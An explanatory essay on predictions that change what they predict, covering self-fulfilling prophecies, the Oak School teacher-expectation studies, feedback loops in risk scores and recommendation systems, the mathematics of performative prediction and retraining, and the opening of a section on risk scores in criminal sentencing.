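# Predictions that change what they predict: feedback loops in algorithmic decisions, recommendations and AI advice

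## What does it mean for a prediction to change what it predicts?

A prediction is a claim about something still unknown, and people usually judge it by whether it comes true. In doing so, they assume that the prediction doesn't affect the outcome. This is a safe assumption for the weather, since a forecast of rain may change how many people carry umbrellas but not whether it rains. But a forecast of a bank run can cause one. A bank lends out much of the money its customers deposit and cannot repay everyone at once, so customers who hear that a run is coming have good reason to join it by withdrawing their savings before others do.

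A *performative prediction* is one whose use affects the outcome it predicts. It is *self-fulfilling* if its use brings about the predicted outcome, as with the bank, and *self-defeating* if its use makes that outcome less likely. Traffic forecasts are often self-defeating. In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the machine-learning research, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe a service that predicts light traffic on a route, which leads drivers to switch to it until traffic builds up. Whether a prediction is performative depends on exactly what it predicts. The rain forecast would be performative if it predicted how many people will get wet.

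In a *feedback loop*, outcomes influenced by a prediction also become data for later predictions. A rumour that causes a bank run is performative, but it creates no feedback loop unless somebody uses that run to forecast later ones.

### From economic forecasts to machine learning

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, used this phenomenon to argue against economic forecasting in his 1928 book *Wirtschaftsprognose*. He thought it was hopeless to chart the course of the economy with the new statistics of the 1920s, as many of his contemporaries wanted to do. If a forecast has enough authority and reach, he argued, businesses will act on it and change the economy, so the forecast will no longer describe it accurately. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that he believed this difficulty affected predictions about the social world in general.

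Morgenstern's argument proves less than he wanted, because a published forecast can move the outcome toward the forecast, as in a bank run, rather than away from it. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that under fairly mild conditions there is some forecast that will still come true after it is published and everyone has reacted to it. According to the historical note *It Is “In Principle” Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020), Morgenstern was also pessimistic because he thought economic samples were too small and too mixed to support statistical induction, an objection that would apply even if nobody read the forecasts.

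Twenty years later the American sociologist Robert K. Merton described the opposite case and gave it the name still used today. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, defined such a prophecy as a false definition of a situation that evokes new behaviour, which in turn makes the false definition true. His example was a parable set in 1932 about the fictitious Last National Bank, which flourishes until a rumour of insolvency brings depositors to its counters. The queues frighten other depositors into joining them, and within two days the bank fails. By contrast, he remarked, predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. He wrote that self-fulfilling prophecies lead to a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right all along. Merton mentioned the self-defeating counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy",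 only in a footnote.

Merton's real subject was racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that Black workers were strikebreakers. Exclusion left Black workers with few jobs except those vacated by strikes, so the unionists helped cause the strikebreaking they cited. Merton saw a test of this account in the industries whose unions had since admitted Black members, where Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared.

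The historical record supports the bank parable less well. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used newspaper reports to identify 3,984 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934, and found that most did not end in failure. The closest cases to Merton's rumour are 53 runs on national banks that newspapers attributed to misinformation or confusion. Only 11% of those led to failure, and the banks that failed were already weak or fraudulent. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, had reached a similar view from earlier studies, including one of the Chicago panic of 1932, where the parable is set. A rumour that there will be a run can easily produce one, but a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent seldom makes it insolvent, so the two predictions need separate evidence.

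The word "performative" comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it in a 1956 radio talk for utterances that do something instead of reporting something. A person who says "I do" at a wedding, for example, is marrying, not describing a marriage. The French sociologist Michel Callon later applied the idea to economics. Mackenzie (2006) explains in *Is Economics Performative?* that to call economics performative is to argue that it does things, rather than only describing an external reality.

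His main example is the Black–Scholes model, a formula for pricing options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price on or before a set date. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* reports that when the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in April 1973, call options traded at 30 to 40% above the model's prices. One of the first traders to use the model at first thought it was a joke. Its inventors persuaded him that the options were overpriced, and he began selling them. Fischer Black, one of the inventors, sold sheets of the model's prices, which some traders quoted directly. MacKenzie and Bamford are cautious about how much of the later change in prices to credit to the model, because much else was changing at the same time. They also describe the reverse effect, in which using a model undermines its own assumptions. Their main example is the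 stock market crash of October 1987. Traders bought and sold shares to offset the risks of their options, as the model recommended, and this trading helped produce the kind of price movements that the model treated as extremely improbable.

Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objects that using Austin's word this way blurs the difference between constituting something and causing it. Saying "I do" is part of getting married, whereas publishing an option price at most causes other people to trade at that price. MacKenzie and Bamford concede the point and say that they are dealing with causal effects. The computer scientists who adopted the word, beginning with Juan Perdomo and colleagues in 2020, also use it in the causal sense. This sense is clearer because a causal claim always raises the question of what would have happened without the prediction, and evidence can bear on that question.

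### The four elements of a self-fulfilling prediction

Merton's brief definition leaves out how a prediction, whether from a person or a computer, affects the outcome. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) divides this process into four elements, using a famous classroom experiment as its running example.

In an experiment they described in 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave all the children at an elementary school, known as Oak School, a nonverbal intelligence test and told the teachers that it predicted intellectual "blooming". They then chose about 20% of the children at random, gave each teacher the names of those in her class, and said that these children's scores pointed to remarkable gains over the next eight months. Because the choice was random, the only systematic difference between the two groups was what the teachers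 expected of them. Eight months later the children took the same test, and across the school as a whole, those on the lists had gained significantly more than the rest.

The prediction could have had an effect only if the teachers *treated it as credible*. King and Mertens stress that people may find a prediction credible for reasons that have little to do with evidence. People accept a prediction because the predictor has a reputation, because others rely on it, because it is agreeable, because it is the only one available, or because their employer has designed a procedure around it. At Oak School the evidence was fictitious, and the teachers believed the prediction because of the researchers' authority. There is some direct evidence that credibility matters. Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, combined 18 experiments of the same type and found that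 the effect was smaller when teachers already knew their pupils better, presumably because teachers who had watched a child for months relied less on a list from strangers.

The teachers then had to *employ the prediction*, which means relying on it in some way. They could do so openly, by setting a child harder exercises, or just by coming to expect more of the child. Publishing a prediction also counts as employing it. This step doesn't require a human. A computer employs its own prediction when it predicts interest in a product and automatically displays the advertisement.

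Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, disagrees with King and Mertens on this point. He thinks an agent must come to believe the prediction and change behaviour accordingly. He imagines a scholar who predicts how many papers will appear in a certain class of journals, then publishes the prediction in one of them, adding the one paper needed to make it correct. Harel would rather not count this case, because nobody has reacted to the prediction. His restriction suits his own topic, the testing of scientific theories, but it would be awkward for automated prediction, where the person affected often never learns of the prediction.

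Next, the *system must be sensitive to that use of the prediction*. King and Mertens speak of a system because the influence can be indirect. A teacher's expectation may affect a pupil's test score through the choice of exercises, the tone of feedback or the behaviour of classmates. Rain is not sensitive to anything people do with a forecast, so forecasting rain does not change whether it falls.

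These three elements are enough to make a prediction performative. To be self-fulfilling, it must also come true because of how people or machines used it. The children on the lists had to improve, and the teachers' actions had to be the cause.

Later estimates of how much the favoured children improved are smaller. Biggs reports that Raudenbush put the effect at 0.32 of a standard deviation under the most favourable conditions, which would place 63% of the favoured children above the midpoint of the others. Rosenthal himself found no effect when he repeated the experiment at another school, according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021). In *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, Jussim and Harber (2005) conclude from 35 years of research that such effects are real, typically small, and perhaps more likely to fade than to build up, though they say effects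 may be powerful among pupils from stigmatised groups.

### Behaviour, measurement and what would have happened anyway

Suppose a teacher reads a prediction that a pupil will succeed, and the pupil finishes the year with a high mark. The teacher may have assigned harder work, from which the pupil learned more. This is an *effect on behaviour* (King and Mertens call it substantive sensitivity), because using the prediction changed the thing predicted. Or the teacher may have taught exactly as before and the pupil learned nothing extra, but the teacher, expecting good work, marked a middling essay generously. This is an *effect on measurement* (King and Mertens call it interpretive sensitivity), because using the prediction changed only how the teacher judged the work.

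The more vaguely a prediction is worded, the more it can affect how the outcome is measured. If the prediction is "This pupil will do well", the teacher must decide what counts as doing well. The teacher has almost no such discretion with "This pupil will answer at least forty of fifty multiple-choice questions correctly", but could still make it come true by teaching harder. Outside the classroom, it can also be unclear whether a prediction changed an outcome or its measurement when recording that outcome depends on somebody's judgement or attention, as with an arrest.

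Biggs would call the generous marking confirmation bias rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy, because his definition requires the pupil to really become able. That distinction seems sensible for a sociologist interested in how beliefs change reality, but it is less helpful for someone studying algorithms, since an algorithm learns from the recorded mark and has no access to the ability behind it. An effect on measurement can therefore corrupt later predictions as thoroughly as an effect on behaviour, but it calls for a different remedy.

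King and Mertens separate three possibilities for whether the prediction affected the result of the pupil with the high mark.

In a *transformative* case, the pupil would not have succeeded without the prediction. The teacher set harder exercises because of it, and the pupil did well on them. Most people have this case in mind when they speak of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

In an *operative* case, the exercises and the pupil's response are the same, and the prediction still causes the pupil's success. But if the teacher had never seen the prediction, the pupil would have found another source of motivation and succeeded anyway. King and Mertens compare this to a careless bonfire that starts a forest fire shortly before lightning would have started a similar one.

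In a *self-securing* case, the prediction inclines the teacher to mark generously, but the pupil's work is excellent and earns a high mark without that generosity. If the work had been poorer, the teacher's bias would have raised the mark. The prediction guaranteed the high mark without causing it, and King and Mertens do not count it as self-fulfilling.

Somebody who sees only the prediction and the mark cannot tell these apart, or tell any of them from an ordinary correct prediction about a talented pupil. The distinctions depend on what would have happened without the prediction, which King and Mertens admit is often hard to establish. They matter because withdrawing a prediction changes the outcome if the prediction is transformative, but only the route to that outcome if it is operative. Many historical bank failures look operative in this sense, with panic affecting when the bank failed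 but not whether it did. Liberty Street Economics' *Bank Failures* (2026) reports that in most cases a run triggered or hastened the failure of a bank that was already weak, and that American examiners named runs or liquidity problems as the cause in fewer than 20 of over 2,000 failures.

Definitions differ here too. Biggs requires that a different belief would have led to a different outcome, which excludes operative cases. He also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand the process and think their belief merely reflects the facts. King and Mertens require neither, and a medical example supports them on the second point. Doctors predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma, so they withdraw life support and the patient dies. Everyone involved may understand that the prognosis led to the death, but the prognosis has still fulfilled itself, and the death gives no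 indication of whether the prognosis was right.

### Risk scores, recommendation systems and retraining

Two kinds of software now make predictions of this sort in very large numbers. The first produces *risk scores*, which are numerical estimates of how likely a person is to reoffend, default on a loan, drop out of school or fall ill. To build it, a developer collects records of past cases, each containing facts about a person (age, income, earlier convictions) and the outcome that followed. In a process called training, a computer searches for the rule that best connects the facts with the outcomes. This rule, called a model, is then used to calculate a score for a new person, which a judge, lender or doctor typically considers when making a decision.

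A *recommendation system* is software that ranks content by predicting what each user will click, watch or buy, based on records of what users did before. The platform usually acts on these predictions without an official reviewing them. If the model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, which, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, makes the visitor more likely to click on it. If the prediction was about clicking, the display changed the behaviour being predicted, but if it was about liking, the display may have changed only the record of clicks, because people also click on things they turn out not to enjoy.

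A risk score can make the outcome it predicts more or less likely, depending on how people act on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, contrasts two hospital models. One estimates a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to stop life-saving treatment, which makes the prediction self-fulfilling. The other estimates the chance that a discharged patient will soon be back in hospital. A high estimate prompts follow-up care that may keep the patient at home, as the hospital wants, making the prediction self-defeating.

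Their lending example shows how a model's prediction can affect the data used to train the next model. A model gives an applicant a high probability of default, so the bank grants the loan at a high interest rate. The higher payments strain the applicant's budget, and the applicant defaults. The prediction is performative even if the bank never uses the record of that default. But the bank stores the record with the facts about the applicant, and its developers later fit the model again on newer data that includes it. This is *retraining*, which developers do routinely because old records gradually stop describing current customers. If the records leave out the interest rate, the new model will attribute the default entirely to the applicant's characteristics. It may then give similar people higher probabilities of default, and the bank may charge them higher rates, creating a feedback loop.

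The bank could also have refused the loan. It would then have had no repayment or default to record, and as Fybish and Susnjak observe, the data for later models would cover only the applicants the earlier model had favoured. Someone the model wrongly scored as a bad risk would have no chance to show the error by repaying a loan.

Self-defeating predictions can also affect the data used to retrain a model. Suppose follow-up care keeps patients with high readmission scores from returning to the hospital. The hospital's new records will then contain many patients with worrying histories who were not readmitted. If those records don't show who received the extra care, a model retrained on them could predict a low risk for similar patients, who might then be sent home without that care.

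## What happens when a model is retrained on data it has influenced?

When a bank retrains its model on defaults that its interest rates helped to cause, the predictions might settle, climb from one version to the next, or swing between high and low. Which of these happens depends largely on how strongly outcomes respond to predictions. Economists solved a simpler version of this problem in the 1950s, involving a single published forecast and no retraining.

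### A forecast that comes true after publication

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked when a public forecast can come true even though people react to it. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election forecasts, which may lead voters to switch to the predicted winner or to the predicted loser. The answer depends on the *response function* R, which gives the outcome R(p) that results from publishing the prediction p. The forecast comes true when R(p) = p.

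If the forecast is a candidate's share of the vote, the argument can be drawn on a square, with the published share running along the bottom from 0 to 1 and the resulting share running up the side. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right contains every point where forecast and result agree. The response function, which gives the result for each published share, is a line from the left edge to the right edge. The result can't be less than 0, so the line starts on or above the diagonal. It can't be more than 1, so the line ends on or below the diagonal. If the line has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast published at that point comes true. The line may touch the diagonal in several places, and the forecast at each one would come true if published. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who present the argument this way, note that in one dimension it is the intermediate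 value theorem from calculus. The general proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

Some forecast is guaranteed to match the outcome it produces only if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. This condition fails when people act on a cutoff. If a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below 60%, pupils at 59% and 61% face different prospects, and there may be no forecast that matches the outcome it produces.

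Even where continuity holds, the result establishes that a correct forecast exists without giving the forecaster a way to find it. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still described it as showing that "conceptually at least one correct prediction exists" in most self-defeating cases. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the question to a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

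Developers of predictive models don't know the response function either, but they can try a prediction, record what happens, refit the model and repeat.

### Three groups on probation

Suppose a probation service predicts what share of a certain group will reoffend. When the prediction is high, officers supervise the group more strictly, which causes some people to lose jobs that would have kept them from reoffending. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the share who reoffend is 0.2 + 0.5p, where p is the predicted share. Then 20% would reoffend if the service predicted 0, and every 10 percentage points added to the prediction would raise the actual rate by 5 percentage points.

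The developer records 1 for each person who reoffends and 0 for each who does not, then chooses the single prediction that minimises the average squared difference from these numbers. That prediction equals the observed reoffending rate. If the service starts with a prediction of 0.20, 30% reoffend, so the retrained model predicts 0.30. With further retraining, 35% reoffend, then 37.5%, and the predictions settle at 0.40, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.40. The model now looks perfectly calibrated, because it predicts 40% and 40% reoffend. The service could not tell from the latest records that half of this reoffending comes from its own use of the prediction.

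Suppose instead that officers respond to high predictions with job training, so that predictions are self-defeating. In a second group, the share who reoffend is 0.6 − 0.5p. In a third group, which responds more strongly, it is 0.88 − 1.2p, or zero if that is negative. The table shows the prediction used in each round if the service starts at 0.20 for each group and retrains on the latest round's records.

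| Round | 0.2 + 0.5p | 0.6 − 0.5p | 0.88 − 1.2p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.112 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.425 | 0.746 |
| 5 | 0.388 | 0.388 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.394 | 0.406 | 0.880 |
| 7 | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0 |

With a slope of −0.5, the predictions overshoot and undershoot by less each time, and they also settle at 0.40. With a slope of −1.2, they never settle. A prediction of 0 brings no training, and 88% reoffend. The next model predicts 88%, the service provides enough training that nobody reoffends, and the model after that predicts 0 again. The 1954 result guarantees that a correct forecast still exists for this group, and it is again 0.40, but retraining moves the predictions away from it.

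### When retraining converges

Real models give different predictions to different people, so a general theory needs more than a response function for one number. Juan Perdomo and colleagues published such a theory in 2020. They describe a model by its parameters, written θ (theta), which are the numbers that training adjusts. The *distribution map*, written D(θ), gives the data a population will produce once model θ is in use. These data include facts about people as well as their outcomes, since loan applicants, for example, may change their payment patterns to get a better score. A *loss* is the penalty for one prediction, such as its squared error. In statistics, *risk* is a model's average loss on a dataset, so Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average loss of model θ on the data the population produces when a different model, φ (phi), is in use.

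A *stable model* is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model again. A *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest error when each model is tested on the data its own deployment produces. It minimises the *performative risk*, Risk(θ, D(θ)). In the first probation group, the stable model predicts 0.40.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point if

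ε < γ / β.

Here ε (epsilon) is the *sensitivity* of the distribution map, which limits how far the data distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit. Statisticians measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if each were a pile of soil. For the three probation groups, the sensitivity is the absolute value of the slope, which is 0.5, 0.5 and 1.2.

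γ (gamma) measures *strong convexity*, which is how sharply the loss curves upward as the parameters move away from their best values. The same change in the data can shift the lowest point of the loss much further when the loss is nearly flat around that point than when it curves steeply. β (beta) measures *smoothness*, which here means how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change. For squared error on a single number, γ and β are both 2, so the theorem requires a sensitivity below 1. The first two probation groups meet this condition, but the third does not.

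The proof compares two models that are a distance d apart. The sensitivity bound means that the data they produce are at most εd apart. Smoothness then ensures that the slopes of the average loss on those two sets of data differ by at most βεd, and strong convexity limits the distance between the two best-fitting models to at most βεd/γ. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting point. In the first probation group the factor is one half, and the gap to 0.40 halves every round, from 0.20 to 0.10 to 0.05.

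Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that retraining may fail to converge if any one of the three assumptions is missing. They also report that when developers work from samples and only partly refit the model each time, convergence needs essentially the same limit on sensitivity, but developers must choose how often to deploy. Deploying after every small update works well when the model's influence is weak. When its influence is larger, gathering more data and refining the model before releasing it is faster.

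### A stable model need not be a good one

At the stable prediction of 0.40, the average squared error in the first group is 0.24. If the service always predicted 0, 20% of the group would reoffend, so the prediction would be badly calibrated, but its error would be lower, at 0.20.

Squared error has two sources. If the true rate is r and the prediction is p, the average error is (r − p)² + r(1 − r). The term (r − p)² measures the gap between the predicted and actual rates, and retraining reduces it to zero. The term r(1 − r) reflects how hard individual outcomes are to guess. It is largest when half the group reoffends and zero when everyone or nobody does. Ordinary statistics treats r as fixed, so a developer can reduce r(1 − r) only with better information about individuals. Here the prediction influences r, and a prediction of 0 lowers r to a level where outcomes are easier to guess.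 For this group the total error is 0.2 + 0.1p, so 0 is the performative optimum.

Fewer people reoffend at this optimum than under the stable model, but only by coincidence. If the response function is 0.3 + 0.5p instead of 0.2 + 0.5p, the error becomes 0.3 − 0.1p, and the performative optimum is to predict that everyone will reoffend, after which 80% do. The stable prediction is then 0.60, and 60% reoffend. Neither solution is chosen to reduce the number of people who return to prison, because the loss measures only prediction error.

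The performative risk of a model can be split to show these effects. Let φ be the model in use now, and θ a model that might replace it. Then, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write it,

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The equation is true by cancellation. Its first term, Risk(θ, D(φ)), is the new model's error on the existing data, and reducing it is *learning* in the usual sense. The bracketed term is the change in error caused by the new model's effect on the data. Making that term negative is *steering*, which lowers prediction error by changing people or outcomes instead of learning about them.

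Suppose the service replaces the stable prediction of 0.40 with 0 for the original group. On current data, where 40% reoffend, this raises the error from 0.24 to 0.40. Once the new prediction is in use, reoffending falls to 20% and the error falls to 0.20, below the original 0.24. All of the improvement comes from steering, so a service that tested the change on its existing records would reject it. A firm can steer people only as far as its predictions influence them, so a recommendation system that chooses what its users see may be able to steer much more than a small lender can.

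A stable model is easier to recognise than an optimal one. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, developers can check stability by refitting the model to the data it has produced and seeing whether they get the same model back. To confirm that a model is optimal, they would have to know how every other model would perform on its own resulting data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where the data people see don't challenge what they already believe.

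Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that stable models can be far from optimal and looked for ways to minimise performative risk directly. They found conditions on the loss and the distribution map under which performative risk is convex, so a developer can reach the minimum through successive changes that each reduce the risk. These conditions are demanding, because performative risk can have several local minima even if the loss has only one. When it has several, developers have to try different models. Unless they can reliably simulate the population, this means deploying models they suspect are worse, which affects real borrowers or people on probation. Each deployment gives them more than that model's error, because they can also score any other model on the resulting data.

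### Accurate forecasts are always possible and may be useless

The 1954 result required continuity and gave no method for finding accurate predictions. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removed both limitations. He proved that a forecaster can efficiently find accurate predictions however people respond to them, as long as outcomes lie within fixed bounds and predictions affect outcomes but not the facts recorded about people. By accurate he means *multicalibrated*, which requires predictions to match observed rates overall, and also within each of many groups and at each level of prediction.

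His method uses algorithms that computer scientists designed for a harsher problem, in which an adversary sees the prediction rule in each round before choosing the outcomes. These algorithms keep the accumulated calibration error small whatever the adversary does. They also work on a population that reacts to forecasts, because it can't be worse than an adversary who is trying to defeat them. After many rounds, the forecaster picks one of the rules the algorithm has used at random for each new case. This random choice removes the need for continuity, and the method needs about as much data and computing as ordinary prediction.

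But Perdomo also shows that such accurate forecasts can be of little use. In his example, the forecaster knows nothing that distinguishes one person from another. If the published probability p is at most 0.5, the outcome occurs with probability p + 0.01, and if p is above 0.5, with probability p − 0.01. So no published probability is exactly right. But a forecaster who flips a coin to choose between 0.5 and a number very slightly above it is right on average, and passes every calibration test that treats those two numbers the same.

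This forecaster's squared error is about 0.25, the same as for guessing fair coin tosses, and no other prediction rule in this setting has a higher error. Always predicting 0 leads to an outcome rate of 1% and always predicting 1 leads to a rate of 99%, but both rules have an error of 0.01. A developer who cared only about error would be indifferent between the two, even if the outcome were a heart attack. Perdomo's framework allows other losses, including one that counts good outcomes, but the developer then has to decide which outcomes are good.

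### Retraining on older data

Perdomo's theorem concerns forecasts that affect only outcomes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends the approach to models that also change the facts about people, and to any distribution map. It uses "no-regret" algorithms, whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. If the developer picks at random among all the models such an algorithm has produced, the mixture is stable, meaning that no single model would have done better on the data the mixture generates.

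This would not be achievable without randomising, because a single stable model may not exist. Even if one does, it can be hard to find. Farina and Perdomo report that Anagnostides and colleagues have shown that, once sensitivity exceeds the limit in the convergence theorem, finding a stable model can be as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. That class includes finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, which computer scientists believe has no efficient general solution.

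Fitting each new model to all the records so far, instead of only the latest ones, is an ordinary way of retraining that qualifies as a no-regret algorithm when the loss is strongly convex. In the third probation group, the service again starts by predicting 0.20, and 64% reoffend. It then predicts 0.64, and 11.2% reoffend. A model fitted to both rounds predicts their average, 0.376, and the next two predictions are 0.394 and 0.397, approaching the stable value of 0.40. Including the older records reduces the overreaction that kept the predictions swinging. Khorsandi and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, likewise found settings in which using past data improves convergence.

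These results give developers a reason to keep some old data when they retrain. But training on a mix of old and new data only makes the model stable, and a stable model may be as far from optimal as Perdomo's coin-flipping forecaster.

### Which patterns survive retraining

Hardt (2026) argues in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that, under suitable conditions, retraining reduces the influence of the first model's predictions, contrary to the common worry that it amplifies that influence. He assumes that each outcome is the sum of a stable signal, which doesn't depend on the model, and the model's prediction multiplied by the feedback strength. In the first probation group, the stable signal is 0.2 and the feedback strength is 0.5.

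Hardt's main illustration is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives videos with higher predictions better placement. Suppose video A would get 1 minute of viewing on quality alone and video B would get 2, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes through better placement. With plain retraining, the predictions grow without limit because each round's feedback is larger than the last prediction. His remedy is *regularisation*, a penalty on large predictions that developers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. In his model, the penalty divides each new prediction by a fixed number, which must exceed the feedback strength (1.5 here). If that number is 3, the predictions settle at about 0.67 minutes for A and 1.33 for B.

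These predictions preserve the ranking by quality. B's prediction ends up twice as high as A's, in proportion to their quality, whatever predictions the platform started with. Hardt concludes that even if clicks depend 90% on display ranking and 10% on the item's quality, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality. He gets a similar result by rescaling all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. This works however strong the positive feedback is, but takes longer when the feedback is stronger.

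However, people will watch A for 2 minutes and B for 4, three times as long as predicted. This error hardly matters to a platform that only needs to rank videos, but it would matter to a judge who reads a score as a probability.

The ranking is also reliable only if feedback is equally strong for everyone. Hardt finds that when its strength varies, the stable predictions need not align with the stable signal. For example, two probation groups might both reoffend at 20% if the service predicted 0. If officers act on predictions for one group, with the feedback strength of 0.5 used above, and ignore them for the other, retraining settles at 0.40 for the first group and 0.20 for the second. The model then rates the first group as twice as risky, although the groups differ only in how officers respond to the score. Since institutions seldom treat all groups alike, this case seems more relevant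 to risk scores than the uniform one.

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text that earlier models generated. If a fixed share of each new training set is fresh, high-quality real text, the gap between the model and that text shrinks by the same share every round, so 10% fresh text closes a tenth of the remaining gap. Keeping all the old generated text in the training pool slows this narrowing but doesn't prevent it. The calculation assumes that every model reproduces its training data exactly, so it leaves out the gradual loss of rare material through imperfect sampling, which is one of the main reasons people worry that models trained on their own output will degrade.

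### Memory, unknown responses and neural networks

Under the distribution map, a given model always produces the same data, whatever models came before it. In practice, a model's effects can outlast it. Someone who lost a job under strict supervision doesn't get it back when next year's model lowers their score. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the data depend on the population's previous state as well as on the current model. They point out that groups learn about a new model at different speeds, so the data can keep shifting while the model stays the same. They prove that retraining still converges under a broader version of the sensitivity condition. *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021) models individuals similarly, with each person's next state depending on their present one. Farina and Perdomo's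 result on mixtures also covers data that depend on the whole history of deployed models.

A harder problem in practice is that nobody knows the sensitivity, because it depends on how people would respond to models that no one has deployed. Kehrenberg and colleagues sort the research by how much the developer knows about the distribution map. At one extreme, the developer can simulate the population's response and retrain as often as needed without deploying a model. At the other, the developer has only samples from the models deployed so far, and any estimate of the map introduces its own errors.

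In Hardt's model, two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the feedback. The predictions for the first probation group went from 0.20 to 0.30 to 0.35. The second step was half the size of the first, so the feedback strength is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 × 0.20 from 0.30 leaves a stable signal of 0.20. The service can then calculate, without more retraining, that the stable prediction is 0.40 and that its predictions would cause half of the reoffending at that point. The test is attractive because many institutions already have the successive versions of their models, but it works only if nothing else changed between rounds. Hardt shows that if the stable signal or the feedback drifts over time, the ratio of successive steps no longer identifies the feedback. If a recession began between the second round and the third, the service could not use this method alone to separate the recession's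 effect from the score's.

The original theorem also requires a strongly convex loss, which rules out modern neural networks. Their loss has many low points, and very different parameters can give identical predictions, so there is no single, sharply defined best fit, which the proof requires. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids part of this difficulty by making the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This is also more realistic, since a borrower reacts to an interest rate and not to the numbers inside a network. The loss then has to be well behaved only as a function of the predictions, as squared error is, and need not be convex in the parameters. The result still assumes that the developer finds the best-fitting network at every retraining, which is rarely possible to verify. Farina and Perdomo also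 drop strong convexity, but their guarantees for gradient descent, the standard training method, still need a convex loss. For the large networks behind many recommendation systems, the theory is therefore more reliable for identifying possible effects of retraining than for predicting which will occur.

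## Do risk scores used in sentencing change who reoffends?

In one of the invented probation groups, a prediction of high risk led to strict supervision, which made people lose their jobs and led some of them to reoffend. Courts could produce the same pattern with prison sentences. The philosophers Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2024) argue in *Making a Murderer* that a risk score can help cause the crime it predicts if scores affect sentences and prison makes people more likely to offend afterwards.

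Khosrowi and van Basshuysen invent an 18-year-old, called Terrell in their 2023 draft and Tyler in the published paper. Police arrest him for possessing methamphetamine with intent to sell. He has no criminal record, but a tool rates his risk of reoffending as high, so the judge rules out probation and gives him the maximum sentence of five years. In prison a cellmate extorts money from him, and he joins a gang for protection. Within six months of his release he shoots a man dead. The prediction has come true, but Terrell might have received probation and never met the gang if the judge had not relied on it.

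Khosrowi and van Basshuysen claim only that such a chain of events is possible. Finding out whether it happens in real courts requires evidence on whether scores change the sentences judges give, and on how prison affects reoffending. If a score doesn't change the sentence, it can't affect reoffending that way. If prison makes people less likely to reoffend, a high score that leads a judge to imprison someone makes its own prediction less likely to come true.

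### Where courts use risk scores

Statistical prediction entered American criminal justice through parole. In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess developed a tool to predict which prisoners would violate parole, as Laufer (2019) recounts in *Compounding Injustice*. Officials now also use risk scores to set bail, choose sentences, place prisoners and decide how closely to supervise people on probation. Almost all the tools are checklists that add up points for facts such as age, gender and earlier convictions. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely known tool for bail decisions, uses nine factors to produce separate scores for missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime.

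The *Online Appendix* by Stevenson and Doleac (2023) lists 27 states that use some form of risk assessment in sentencing and six more where at least one county uses or permits it. Practices vary widely. Kentucky law tells judges to consider the results, New York encourages but does not require their use, and Iowa's supreme court allows it. Pennsylvania's tool identifies people at especially high or low risk so that judges can seek more information about them. Many entries rest on statutes and surveys from 2015 or earlier, so the list is better evidence that states have adopted these tools than that judges rely on them today.

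### Eric Loomis and the score he could not check

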